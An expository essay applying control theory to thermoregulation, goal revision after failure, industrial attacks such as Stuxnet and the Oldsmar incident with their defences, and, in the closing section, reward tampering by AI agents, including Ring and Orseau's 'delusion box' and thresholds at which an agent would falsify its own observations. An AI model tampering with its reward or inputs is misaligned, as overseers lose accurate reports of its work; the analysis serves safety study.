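This is the formula for the heated room with an accurate sensor, and H/G is the loop gain. Values from the middle of the team's estimates give a gain of about 28 in a normal mouse and 1.4 in a treated one. In a room at 12 °C, the normal mouse would settle about 0.8 degrees below its reference, and the treated mouse would settle almost 7 degrees below a reference that is already lower than the normal mouse's.

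A weak loop also makes the target harder to estimate because the line on the graph is nearly flat. Takahashi and colleagues caution that they worked with a narrow range of room temperatures. The mice's posture is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the model. At 28 °C a treated mouse sprawled, as mice normally do in the heat. When the room cooled to 12 °C, it curled up, shivered and used more oxygen. The blood vessels in the tail had also widened as the state began, which releases heat. If heat production had simply failed, the mouse should have kept those vessels narrow to save heat.

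Anaesthetized mice in the same study neither changed posture nor used more oxygen in the cold, as expected if their temperature regulation had stopped working. *Central circuit controlling thermoregulatory inversion and torpor-like state* describes a different failure in rats. After a cut across the brain just in front of the dorsomedial hypothalamus, a region that helps drive heat production, cooling can suppress shivering instead of causing it. The loop's sign has reversed, as in Powers and Marken's tracking experiment, so a cold rat makes less heat and gets colder. All these animals can have a low body temperature, and only their response to further cooling distinguishes them.

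The same test separates the Q-neuron state from ordinary daily torpor. A fasting mouse at 28 °C didn't sprawl, and Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier estimates that its reference hardly moved while its response to error became much weaker. Daily torpor doesn't fit any of the three routes well, because the error remains and the mouse spends less energy correcting it.

Fever and torpor may involve some of the same cells. In *Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses*, researchers activated preoptic neurons that carry the EP3 receptor, and the mice cooled from about 36 °C to between 24 and 27 °C. PGE2 inhibits neurons of this type during a fever. Upton, D'Souza and Lang (2021) argue in *QPLOT Neurons* that research on several supposedly different groups of preoptic cells, including Q neurons, is converging on one population. If so, more activity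 in these cells would lower the defended temperature and less would raise it.

### Is there a set-point at all?

T_R is the point where a fitted line meets an axis, not a signal recorded in a mouse's brain, and some physiologists doubt that any such signal exists. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* proposes that shivering, sweating and the other responses belong to independent loops, each with its own sensors and outputs. In this account, no part of the brain has to work out an overall body temperature or compare it with a target, and the loops stay coordinated because they all act on the same body.

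Suppose one control loop triggers shivering below 36.5 °C and another triggers sweating above 37.5 °C. A body with both loops will tend to stay between those temperatures, and an observer could easily conclude that it has a target of 37 °C, although nothing in it represents that temperature. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* treats each threshold as the set-point of its own response and calls the temperature that results from all of them the balance point. *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors* adds that the thermostat comparison is misleading because different parts of the body have different temperatures.

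The best evidence for separate loops comes from rats with damage to the preoptic area, where textbooks usually place the thermostat. In *Neural Substrate of Cold-Seeking Behavior in Endotoxin Shock*, such rats had severely impaired automatic responses to temperature. Yet when they could move between warm and cool places, a small dose of a bacterial toxin made them seek warmth and develop a normal fever. A large dose made them seek cold, as it does in intact rats. The behaviour can therefore work without the region that controls the automatic responses, so a single thermostat in the preoptic area can't explain both, though the result doesn't exclude a target elsewhere in the brain.

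The three routes can work without a single reference temperature. A dog can still correct its temperature by shivering, and warming its hypothalamus can still stop the shivering. A change of reference is then a shift in the thresholds of several control loops. In the treated mice, posture and shivering shifted in the same direction, so "defended temperature" remains a useful description even if no neuron encodes it.

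Sensor and reference are harder to tell apart in fever. Blomqvist (2024), in *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response*, asks why the body's powerful defences against heat don't cancel a fever as soon as it begins. Part of the answer, from two recent sets of experiments, is that PGE2 also acts on the brainstem relay that carries temperature signals from the skin to the hypothalamus. Changing those signals looks more like falsifying a reading than raising a target, but, as with the thermostat, we can't tell which it is from the body's heating response. A second thermometer can still distinguish fever from the dog experiment, in which the hypothalamus was hotter than the rest of the core. Fever doesn't require that temperature difference.

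### What limits each route

Having sensors in several places limits the effect of a false reading in any one of them. If a response depended on an average in which the hypothalamus counted for a quarter, warming the hypothalamus by 4 degrees would shift the average by only 1 degree. The real weights are more complicated and vary between responses. When the brain-warming stopped, how hard the dogs shivered depended on temperature signals from their skin as well as on their lowered core temperature.

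People can choose where to hold a cursor, but they can't directly choose the temperature their body defends, so nobody can decide to defend 35 °C and stop feeling cold. The mind can affect the target indirectly. Singer, Harker and colleagues (1986), in *Hyperthermia Induced by Open-Field Stress Is Blocked by Salicylate*, found that the stress of being in an open space raised rats' temperature and that a fever-reducing drug prevented the rise. They took this as a sign that stress causes a true fever. Drugs can therefore change a target that willpower can't, but it is unclear how far anyone could safely lower it in people. Hrvatin, one of the researchers behind *Neurons that regulate mouse torpor* (2020), told the science journalist Simon Makin that he didn't know whether a human set-point could be changed at all, or by how much.

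A target that moves too far can also kill the animal, so natural selection can act against it. In *Thermoregulation and survival during sepsis*, researchers gave rats a severe infection by puncturing the gut. In a room at 28 °C, temperatures peaked between 38.3 and 40.1 °C in the rats that survived and between 40.5 and 41.9 °C in those that died. The sickest rats may simply have run the highest fevers, but the researchers also varied the room temperature. At 22 °C no infected rat died, however severe the infection. Unlike in the iguanas, cooler surroundings went with better survival. The comparison covers only the first 12 hours, too short to show whether the rats in the cooler room went on to clear the infection.

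## People who fall short of a goal

People often change their goals deliberately, although they can't choose the temperature their bodies maintain. Suppose a student hopes for 80% in an exam and gets 60%. She can study harder for the next exam, settle for 60%, decide that the examiner marked her unfairly, or drop the course. Any of these may stop the gap from bothering her, but only studying is likely to teach her the subject.

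### Four responses to bad news

A feedback intervention is a message to people about their performance. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) proposed a theory of how these messages work, based partly on control theory. People compare the message with a standard and act on the gap, but only if they are paying attention to it. The standards form a hierarchy, as in Powers's theory, with the details of the task at the bottom and a person's view of themselves at the top. People normally focus on a level in between, doing the task well, and feedback changes their behaviour by moving their attention up or down the hierarchy.

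According to the theory, someone who falls short can change their behaviour, change the standard, reject the feedback or leave the situation. The student who studies harder changes the world, and the student who settles for 60% changes the reference. The student who rejects her mark changes the sensor, because she replaces the mark with her own, more flattering estimate while her knowledge of the subject stays the same. Examiners make mistakes, so rejecting a mark sometimes corrects a wrong reading. As with the thermostat, she needs a second assessment to find out whether the first was wrong.

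Leaving is a fourth option. A student who drops the course ends the comparison without changing her work, her opinion of it or her target. In the heated room, this would mean unplugging the thermostat, which stops the error from being computed but doesn't reduce it to zero, and the room stays cold.

Kluger and DeNisi also combined 607 effect sizes from earlier experiments, covering 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, which would lift an average performer above about 66% of people who got no feedback. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Sampling error didn't explain this, and neither did whether the feedback was positive or negative.

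Their explanation is that feedback works less well as attention moves from the task to the self. A comment on one step of a proof keeps a student thinking about the proof, but a class ranking may make her wonder whether she is good at mathematics. The analysis measured performance, so it can't show which of the four responses people chose. People could have performed worse because they lowered their standard or dismissed the feedback, but also because they worried while trying hard. To find out whether the reference changed, researchers have to ask people about their goals more than once.

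### How goals move after failure

Donovan and Williams (2003), in *Missing the mark*, followed 100 college track and field athletes through an eight-week season. The athletes had goals for single competitions and for the season. They were more likely to lower both kinds of goal when they had missed them by a lot. Athletics suits this kind of research because a stopwatch or tape measure leaves little room to dispute the result, so athletes can seldom remove the error by changing the sensor.

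It also mattered whether athletes thought the cause of a poor result would last. A high jumper who blames a lack of talent has more reason to lower her goal than one who blames a cold, since a lasting cause will probably produce the same result again. Lowering the goal is sensible if she has the cause right. But her explanation is a kind of reading, and she could mistake a temporary cause for a lasting one or the reverse.

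Athletes who fell short were also more likely to lower their goals in the second half of the season, when they had fewer chances left to catch up. It is less clear whether believing they could control the causes of the shortfall made a difference. The questions about control had a reliability of only .58, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

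Theories differ on what people should do after a failure. In psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier's version of control theory, a person who is behind schedule should try to catch up, and so may set a more ambitious target for the next step. Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory predicts a lower target, because failure makes people less confident. Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, reviewed 28 studies and found that people generally raised their goals after success and lowered them after failure, as Bandura's theory predicts. Across 29 effect sizes, the gap between performance and goal had an average correlation of .51 with the revision. The correlation was .54 in results that covered only success and .43 in those that covered only failure, and people revised their goals significantly less after failure.

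The .51 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because both variables depend on the old goal. Researchers usually calculate the gap as performance minus the old goal, and the revision as the new goal minus the old goal. If the old goal, the performance and the new goal were three unrelated numbers with the same spread, an unusually high old goal would make both differences low, and the correlation would be .50 even if nobody had reacted to failure.

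Experiments are more convincing here because the researchers decide who gets negative feedback. Theobald and colleagues describe one by Tolli and Schmidt (2008), in which people solved anagrams. Negative feedback made them less confident of success, and lower confidence predicted lower goals.

Carver and Scheier's prediction is more accurate when the steps add up to a fixed total. Suppose a student has ten days to summarize 70 pages but summarizes only 4 on the first day. To finish on time, she must raise her daily target from 7 pages to about 7.3. If she lowers it to 4 instead, she will meet it every day, which removes the daily error. But she won't finish until the third week, which creates an error in the plan that the daily target was supposed to serve.

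Campion and Lord (1982) found that many students who missed the grade they wanted on a midterm exam raised their target for the next one. They also lowered their target for the whole course, but usually only after failing repeatedly. A goal near the top of a hierarchy may therefore stay the same for a while as the goals below it change, but not indefinitely.

### The fox and the grapes

A high jumper who lowers her target from 1.90 to 1.85 metres would presumably still rather clear 1.90. Jon Elster, a political theorist, was more worried about people who stop wanting what they cannot have, which he called adaptive preference formation. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour.

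Elster was criticizing the utilitarian practice of judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't harm him, since he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he can't reach them. If people reduce their wants to match what is available, satisfying those wants is poor evidence that the arrangement is good, just as zero error is poor evidence that a room is warm.

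The fable of the fox and the grapes combines changing the sensor with changing the reference. The fox still likes sweet grapes, but he adopts a convenient false belief that these ones are sour, which is a false reading, and the belief removes his desire for them. Someone could correct him by giving him one to taste, but that would not work on a fox who had stopped liking grapes altogether.

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes the typical adaptive preference as a desire scaled back to what is probable or at least possible, and notes that few critics dismiss such preferences entirely. Elster approved of adjustment through what he called character planning, in which people recognize the limits on their options and deliberately shape their wants to fit. The sour-grapes process instead happens "behind the back" of the person.

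Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that there is a difference but thinks Elster never defined it successfully. Awareness alone can't define it, because people form most of their preferences without noticing, and some of these, such as wanting to eat when hungry, aren't suspect. A person's approval of the preference on reflection isn't enough either. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has been brought up to want to be an obedient wife. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Bringing her wants into line with that ideal would hardly make her more independent.

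Colburn proposes testing whether a preference depends on a covert influence, meaning one that could explain the preference only while it stayed hidden from the person. The fox fails this test because he couldn't keep believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they hang too high. The high jumper passes, since she can say openly that she lowered her target because 1.90 is beyond her this season without undermining her decision.

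### Does giving up make people better off?

Psychologists have mostly asked whether people who let go of unattainable goals feel better. Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues distinguished giving up the old goal (disengagement) from taking up a new one (re-engagement). *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies of these two tendencies and of a more general flexibility about goals. The table gives the resulting correlations. Distress covers problems such as stress, anxiety and depression.

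| Tendency | Well-being | Distress | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up goals | −.03 (not significant) | −.12 | −.13 |
| Taking up new goals | .26 | −.21 | .10 (not significant) |
| General flexibility | .33 | −.27 | .16 |

People who give up goals more readily are slightly less distressed, but they don't report being happier, and they make slightly less progress. The correlation with distress is −.12, so how readily people give up goals accounts for less than 2% of the differences in distress between them. Taking up new goals has a clearer association with well-being. Giving up a goal ends the comparison between it and the person's situation, and taking up a new one gives the person something to work towards again.

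Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Most of the studies measured people only once, so contentment may make it easier to change goals, rather than the other way round. But the longitudinal and experimental studies alone gave similar results, at −.12 for giving up goals and distress and .29 for new goals and well-being. Many of the results come from a questionnaire about how readily people generally adjust their goals, which gives little evidence of whether a particular person was right to abandon a particular goal. In an earlier meta-analysis of 31 samples, giving up goals was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms among people already at risk of depression.

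None of this answers Elster, because the fox, who isn't pining for grapes, would also do well on a questionnaire about distress. Outcomes that depend less on mood would be a better test, and the evidence on them is mildly discouraging. Riddell and colleagues found that giving up goals was associated with somewhat more physical and social impairment (r = .16), a category that includes burnout. The result rests on only 11 effects and barely reached statistical significance, and illness may have forced some of these people to give up their goals.

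People can also give up a goal only partly. Wrosch and others argue that people suffer if they stop pursuing a goal but remain attached to it, or stop caring about it but keep working toward it. For example, someone who no longer applies to medical school but still measures herself against doctors has stopped trying to reduce the error but still perceives it.

### When is a lower goal legitimate?

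If lowering a goal isn't always a fault, there should be some way to tell good revisions from bad ones. One proposal is that people should make them knowingly. This rules out the fox's revision, but also many harmless changes that nobody notices. It also allows some troubling ones. Colburn mentions the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation, in which people with very few options deliberately set out to eliminate the desires that make them unhappy. Colburn's narrower test is whether the preference could survive the discovery of its cause. This allows the harmless changes, but it doesn't obviously rule out self-abnegation either.

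A revision might also have to serve a higher goal, just as higher loops set the references of lower ones. This is the most useful check for everyday goals because people can carry it out. The student with 70 pages to summarize might cut her daily target because she was skimming. That change serves her aim of understanding the book if she can extend the deadline, but not if the exam is on the eleventh day. However, the check doesn't test whether the higher goal is a good one, so Friedman's obedient wife would pass it.

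A third proposal is that a lowered goal should go back up if circumstances improve. A high jumper who aims lower because of an injury should reconsider when it heals, and setting a review date would help the jumper notice a target that has stayed low out of habit. Similarly, a homeowner who turns the thermostat down at night plans to turn it back up. But reversibility doesn't distinguish the jumper from the fox, who might well decide that the grapes were ripe if the vine sagged within reach. Some good revisions are also permanent, since a person who loses the taste for cigarettes while they are unavailable has no reason to want it back.

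The tests work better together, but a revision can pass all of them and still leave something wrong. Theobald and colleagues cite research by Hu and colleagues (2017) in which students of lower socioeconomic status responded to discouraging career feedback with stronger intentions to lower their career goals. Such a student might know exactly why she is aiming lower, do it for a secure income, and be ready to aim higher if she got the money. She would not be making a mistake, but it would be wrong for someone else to treat her modest ambitions as evidence that she has all the opportunities she wants. Much of what is troubling about adaptive preferences is how other people use them, which no test of the person's own reasoning will detect.

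### What makes each route harder

Feedback from a trusted outside source makes it harder to remove the error by changing the sensor. An athlete can't dispute a stopwatch reading for long, and a student will find it harder to dismiss a mark if a second examiner agrees with it. But this doesn't by itself push people towards changing the world. Theobald and colleagues found that goal revisions matched the gap between goal and performance more closely when the feedback included both than when it included the performance alone. Showing people clearly how far they have fallen short may therefore encourage them to change the goal.

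Public commitment makes the reference harder to lower because other people know the original goal. A person can't lower it quietly and may be embarrassed to lower it openly. Private determination seems to do less. In the two studies that Theobald and colleagues found, commitment to a goal made no difference to how people revised it, though one study had only 25 participants. Public commitment also makes good revisions harder. An injured high jumper who has told everyone she will clear 1.90 metres may keep trying when she should rest.

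When somebody else sets the goal, the person who falls short has no authority to change it. A salesperson, for example, can't lower her manager's quota. She can still privately aim for less, like the player in the tracking task who holds the cursor 100 pixels from the target, and her manager will then see a shortfall that she doesn't. She may also find the quota easier to abandon than a goal of her own. Research that Riddell and colleagues cite found that people have more trouble letting go of goals that match their own interests and values than of goals they pursue under pressure. The manager can keep the quota fixed but can't control what the salesperson is trying to do or whether she stays in the job.

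## Industrial plants with falsified readings or changed settings

An industrial controller, like a thermostat, usually can't falsify its own readings or change its own settings, but people can do both from outside. The controller then keeps removing whatever error remains, which may push the plant into a dangerous state. The best-known case of falsified readings is Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at an Iranian uranium plant. For changed settings, it is a 2021 incident at a Florida water plant, which may have been a typing mistake.

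### Recorded readings at Natanz

Stuxnet targeted the plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The centrifuges broke so often that Iran built a protection system that closed valves around any machine that began to vibrate. Closing off several machines in one group raised the gas pressure in the others, so each group also had an exhaust valve. A small controller opened this valve when a sensor showed pressure above the set-point.

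*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes what Stuxnet did to this system, based on an analysis of its code. An early version stopped gas from leaving the centrifuges, so the pressure rose. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The plant's control program, software alarms and operator screens all received the recording.

The exhaust valves could still have released the pressure, because their controllers took readings directly from the pressure sensors. Langner thinks Stuxnet probably changed the sensors' calibration so that any pressure, however high, counted as normal. The valve controllers then had no error to correct and left the valves shut.

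A version from 2009 attacked the speed of the rotors instead. It commanded them to speed up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later it slowed them down and sped them up again. Langner found that recorded readings hid only the pressure attack, although many accounts say they hid the speed attack too. The speed attack suspended the control program, which normally updated the speed stored in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed the stored value would have kept showing the last normal speed. This would have looked right because the rotors normally turn at a constant speed.

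The speed attack therefore combined a false target for the motors with a false reading for the operators. Langner points out that workers could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection.

It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) calls Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Up to 10% of the centrifuges normally failed each year, or about 870 of the 8,692 installed at the peak, so losing 1,000 in a few months was unusual. Yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over roughly the same period. Albright and colleagues also suggest that safety systems beyond Stuxnet's control may have saved some centrifuges.

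### A hundredfold dose at Oldsmar

Water plants add small amounts of sodium hydroxide (lye) to control acidity. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the mouse pointer moving on a computer screen, according to the local broadcaster WUSF (2021). Someone appeared to be using the plant's remote access to change the sodium hydroxide setting. Good Morning America reported that the setting went from about 100 parts per million to 11,100.

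The operator put the setting back at once. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office described an earlier log-in that morning, which had caused no concern because supervisors often connected remotely (*Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant*, 2021). Officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach anyone. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, added that the change would have set off alarms for pH, a measure of acidity (ASCE, *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments*, 2021).

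Two years later, CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* cast doubt on whether there had been an intruder. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Braithwaite, by then the former city manager, called the incident a "non-event" and said the employee who caught the change had probably made it himself by banging on his keyboard.

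Water-ISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, had already suggested that the change could have been a typing error. Someone who meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 but didn't delete the old zeros would have entered 11,000 or 11,100, the two figures that news reports give for the new setting. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that there was no intruder, and the sheriff's office told CyberScoop that the case was still open.

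The danger to the water was the same whoever typed the number, but the cause matters when choosing a defence, because a password that keeps out an intruder won't stop an authorized employee from mistyping.

### Outvoting false sensors

A plant can protect itself against a false sensor by installing several. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) calculated how many false sensors a plant can tolerate and still recover its true state, whatever those sensors show. Fewer than half of the sensors can be false. Almost all of the systems they consider can tolerate any number below half, so such a system with five sensors can tolerate two false ones.

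Suppose a room at 15 °C has five thermometers, each exact unless someone has falsified it. Two false ones show 20 °C, so the readings are 15, 15, 15, 20 and 20. If at most two thermometers can be false, the room must be at 15 °C, since 20 °C would mean that three were false. Averaging the readings would wrongly give 17 °C. The controller should instead choose the temperature that requires the fewest false thermometers.

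If a third thermometer also shows 20, the readings are 15, 15, 20, 20 and 20, and the same rule gives 20. No other rule would help, because a room at 15 with three false thermometers can produce the same readings as a room at 20 with two false ones.

Sensors in a plant mostly measure different things, but a model of the plant's physics can link them, so that a flow meter helps to check a pressure gauge. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, gives a version of the condition for such plants. To tolerate s false sensors, engineers must still be able to work out the plant's state after removing any 2s sensors. The five thermometers can tolerate two false ones, because any one thermometer left after removing four would still show the temperature, but tolerating three would require removing six, which is more than there are. If only one sensor responds to a tank's level, a single false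 reading is enough to hide that level, however many other sensors the plant has.

Recovering the truth is guaranteed only when fewer than half of the sensors are false, but it is sometimes possible when more are. If the three false thermometers showed 18, 20 and 23, the two accurate ones would be the only pair that agreed. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents methods that can recover the truth under certain conditions even when more than half of the sensors are false. An attacker can prevent this by making the false readings agree, as in the example with three readings of 20.

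Even then, the readings may narrow the system's true state to a few possibilities. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) considers how to control a system safely in that case. In the room with three suspect thermometers, a controller could choose a level of heating that would be safe at both 15 and 20 °C.

The number of sensors shows how well a plant is protected only if each one takes separate work to falsify. At Natanz, pressure sensors at different points used the same products and logic, so Langner thinks the same trick worked on all of them. Five thermometers that send their readings through one compromised controller offer little more protection than one.

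### A random signal that a recording lacks

An attacker who replays old readings from every sensor at once also defeats the vote, because the recorded readings all agree. In a plant that runs steadily, the old readings look statistically like live ones. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, the abstract of a talk by the engineer Bruno Sinopoli, compares this to intruders replaying security video during a break-in.

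Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed making the live readings vary in a way that only the plant's operators can predict. The controller adds a small random signal to its normal command, records the signal and checks that the readings respond to it. In the heated room, it might give the heater slightly more or less power each minute. A live thermometer would show the temperature changing in response, while a recording would show changes from the day it was made, which wouldn't match today's signal.

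Suppose for simplicity that each random change affects only the next reading, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and that the thermometer's own noise is equally large. A detector predicts each reading from the latest random change and squares the difference from the actual reading. With a live thermometer, only the noise remains, so the average squared difference is 0.1² = 0.01. A recording also includes the effects of old random changes and lacks the effects of new ones. These two effects each add 0.01, which brings the average to 0.03.

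A threefold rise is easy to notice. If the random changes were only a tenth as large, the average would go from 0.01 to 0.0102, and the detector would need many more readings to distinguish that increase from chance.

Larger random changes make the check more sensitive but also make the room's temperature less steady, even when nobody is attacking. Liu, Mo and Johansson show in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that, in the standard mathematical model, the loss of control quality and the rise in the detector's average that indicates an attack are both proportional to the variance of the random signal. Making the changes a tenth as large therefore reduces both to a hundredth.

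Varying the signal's strength can reduce its drawbacks. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a program to keep the signal weak during normal running and strengthen it when the readings look suspicious. They tested it on an emulated machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a real stepper motor. The method detected replayed readings quickly and balanced energy use and control quality better than signals of fixed strength. Engineers still have to build a model from normal operating data and tune the system for each process.

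*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the idea to camera-based controllers. Nobody can easily write an equation for how a random change in the controls should affect an image, so the method uses a learned model to predict the effect.

Liu and colleagues describe research showing that the basic version of the check can fail against an adversary who also understands how the plant behaves. The check also can't reveal a constant offset, because the readings from a thermometer that is always 5 degrees too high still rise and fall with the heater. At Natanz, the check would have had to run outside the controllers that Stuxnet had taken over.

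### Protecting the settings

The simplest protection for a setting is a hard limit, which makes the controller refuse any value outside a fixed range. At Oldsmar, a ceiling of 200 parts per million would have blocked the setting of 11,100, whether it came from an intruder or a typing mistake. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) mentions a reported attack on a Norwegian dam in 2025, in which the intruders changed reference values and at one point tried to enter 999%. A limit would block that value too, but not a change within the permitted range. Mattos and colleagues warn that small or gradual changes can still raise costs or create unsafe conditions.

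Plants can also require people to prove who they are before changing a setting, and log every change. Authentication could have stopped an outsider at Oldsmar, unless they had stolen a password, but it wouldn't have stopped an employee's mistake. A log of who made each change and from which computer wouldn't have prevented the mistake either, but it might have spared investigators two years of uncertainty about whether there was an intruder.

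*PLCBench* (2026) shows that a setting may have little protection once someone can reach the controller. It tested AI agents on programmable logic controllers (the small computers that run industrial equipment) connected to simulated plants. An agent read data from the controller in 142 runs. In 141 of those, it also made a change that the controller accepted, and in 137 the change affected values relevant to the process. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes, so these figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed at a working plant.

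*PLCBench* recommends that operators let only approved computers connect, authenticate connections where the equipment allows it, and check changes that could affect the process. Unlike a fixed limit, these checks can take account of the plant's current state. For example, opening a valve might be safe when a tank is nearly empty but not when it is full. Where the consequences could be serious, *PLCBench* also recommends independent safety mechanisms that don't depend on values an intruder could change through the same connection.

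A separate shutdown system is one such mechanism. It has its own sensors and fixed limits, does nothing in normal operation, and stops the process if a reading crosses a limit. The pH alarms at Oldsmar offered part of this protection. They measured the water itself, and raising the sodium hydroxide setting wouldn't have changed the pH at which they sounded. However, they would only have alerted the staff, not stopped the process.

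The attacks at Natanz show why the separation matters. The pressure attack ran on the protection system's own controllers, so the equipment meant to detect dangerous pressures also received false readings. The speed attack did not alter the protection system, which Langner expects would have kept isolating centrifuges as they broke.

Operators can also switch to manual control. Mattos and colleagues reviewed 30 cyberattacks on water and wastewater facilities over 11 years and found that none had contaminated the water supply, largely because operators could do this when they noticed something abnormal. The recorded readings at Natanz were meant to keep operators from noticing.

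### Five accurate thermometers at the wrong setting

In the heated room, turning the dial down from 20 to 15 left the temperature at 14.95 °C. If an intruder did that in a room with five accurate thermometers, all five would show 14.95 °C, so a vote among them would be unanimous. Every reading would also respond correctly to the random signal. Better sensors would only help the controller hold the wrong temperature more precisely. Checking Fawzi and colleagues' condition wouldn't reveal the problem, because the condition depends on the plant's physics and sensors but not on the target.

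If someone instead made all five thermometers read 5 degrees too high, the room would be just as cold with the dial at 20. The setting would be within its limits, and the log would correctly show that nobody had changed it.

Researchers who try to protect one part of a control system often assume that another part is sound. *SRLR* (2025) detects when a controller no longer follows its intended logic because someone has altered its program or the software underneath. It assumes that the sensor readings are genuine and leaves their protection to other methods. This is sensible for research, but a plant needs both kinds of protection, just as an inspector of the heated room needed both a second thermometer and a record of the dial.

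A separate shutdown system can protect against both falsified readings and changed settings, because it has its own sensor and a limit that doesn't change with the controller's setting. But it catches only errors large enough to cross that limit. For example, a frost alarm set at 5 °C would not go off in a room at 14.95 °C. Setting it at 15 °C would catch both faults, but it would also go off whenever the owner turned the heating down below 15 °C for the night.

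## The delusion box: agents that can falsify their own input

Outsiders planted software that sent false readings to the controllers at Natanz. An agent that plans ahead and has access to its own sensor could falsify the readings itself, and whether it would depends on what it maximizes.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly acts, observes the result and receives a number called a reward. It chooses its actions to maximize the total reward. The reward function is the rule that computes each reward. In a heated room, the reward function can depend on the temperature only through the thermometer's reading.

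*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The agent might alter the reward function, which is like turning the thermostat's dial, or falsify the information that the function receives. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

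Tampering is different from exploiting a badly chosen rule. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) mentions a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and so learns to turn in circles. Its sensors are accurate, and a better rule would solve the problem. For the car, any rule that relies only on the GPS position will fail.

### A program between the agent and the world

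Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, rules out those that contradict its experience, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then takes the action with the highest expected score. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for theoretical work because it never misses the best plan for lack of computing power.

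Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The box runs a program, d, on every observation:

observation received = d(observation sent).

The function d leaves observations unchanged at first, but the agent chooses a new d as part of each action. The box can produce any reading, whatever the state of the world, much like Powers's imagination mode. The table shows what four agents with different aims would do with the box.

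| Agent | What it maximizes | How it would use the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | To show the highest possible reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations, as soon as possible | To show the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | To show something easy to predict |
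| Knowledge-seeking | What it will have learned by some later step | Not constantly, because the box hides the world |

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as one part of each observation. It can replace that part and leave the rest alone, so it still sees the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world.

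For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it needs 10 steps to actually reach the goal, but the box could show it a convincing false success in 3. Real success is worth 1/2¹⁰ and false success 1/2³, so the box is the better choice if the agent thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 1 in 128.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from observations that rule out many possible environments. It wrote the box's program, so it can learn little about the outside world from the output. Ring and Orseau's argument strictly applies to a version of this agent that already plans with a correct model of its environment. They expect that a version still learning its model would behave in much the same way.

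### How likely the box has to be

The reward-seeking agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects to earn without using the box if the box does exist. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

If the agent tries to use the box, it earns 1 when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't, so trying is worth at least P. If the agent works honestly, it earns r when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't, so honest work is worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The agent will certainly use the box when

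P > P·r + 1 − P,

which rearranges to P·(2 − r) > 1, and so

P > 1/(2 − r).

When honest work earns 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 67%. When it earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%.

The agent may switch earlier, because the derivation assumes the worst case for trying the box and the best case for honest work. If honest work earns r whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the threshold falls to r, which is 50% or 90% in these examples. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce the agent's reward, any chance that the box exists is enough for it to switch.

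Rewarding the agent well for honest work delays its use of the box but doesn't prevent it. The confidence the agent needs before it uses the box is always below 100%, unless honest work already earns the maximum reward, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

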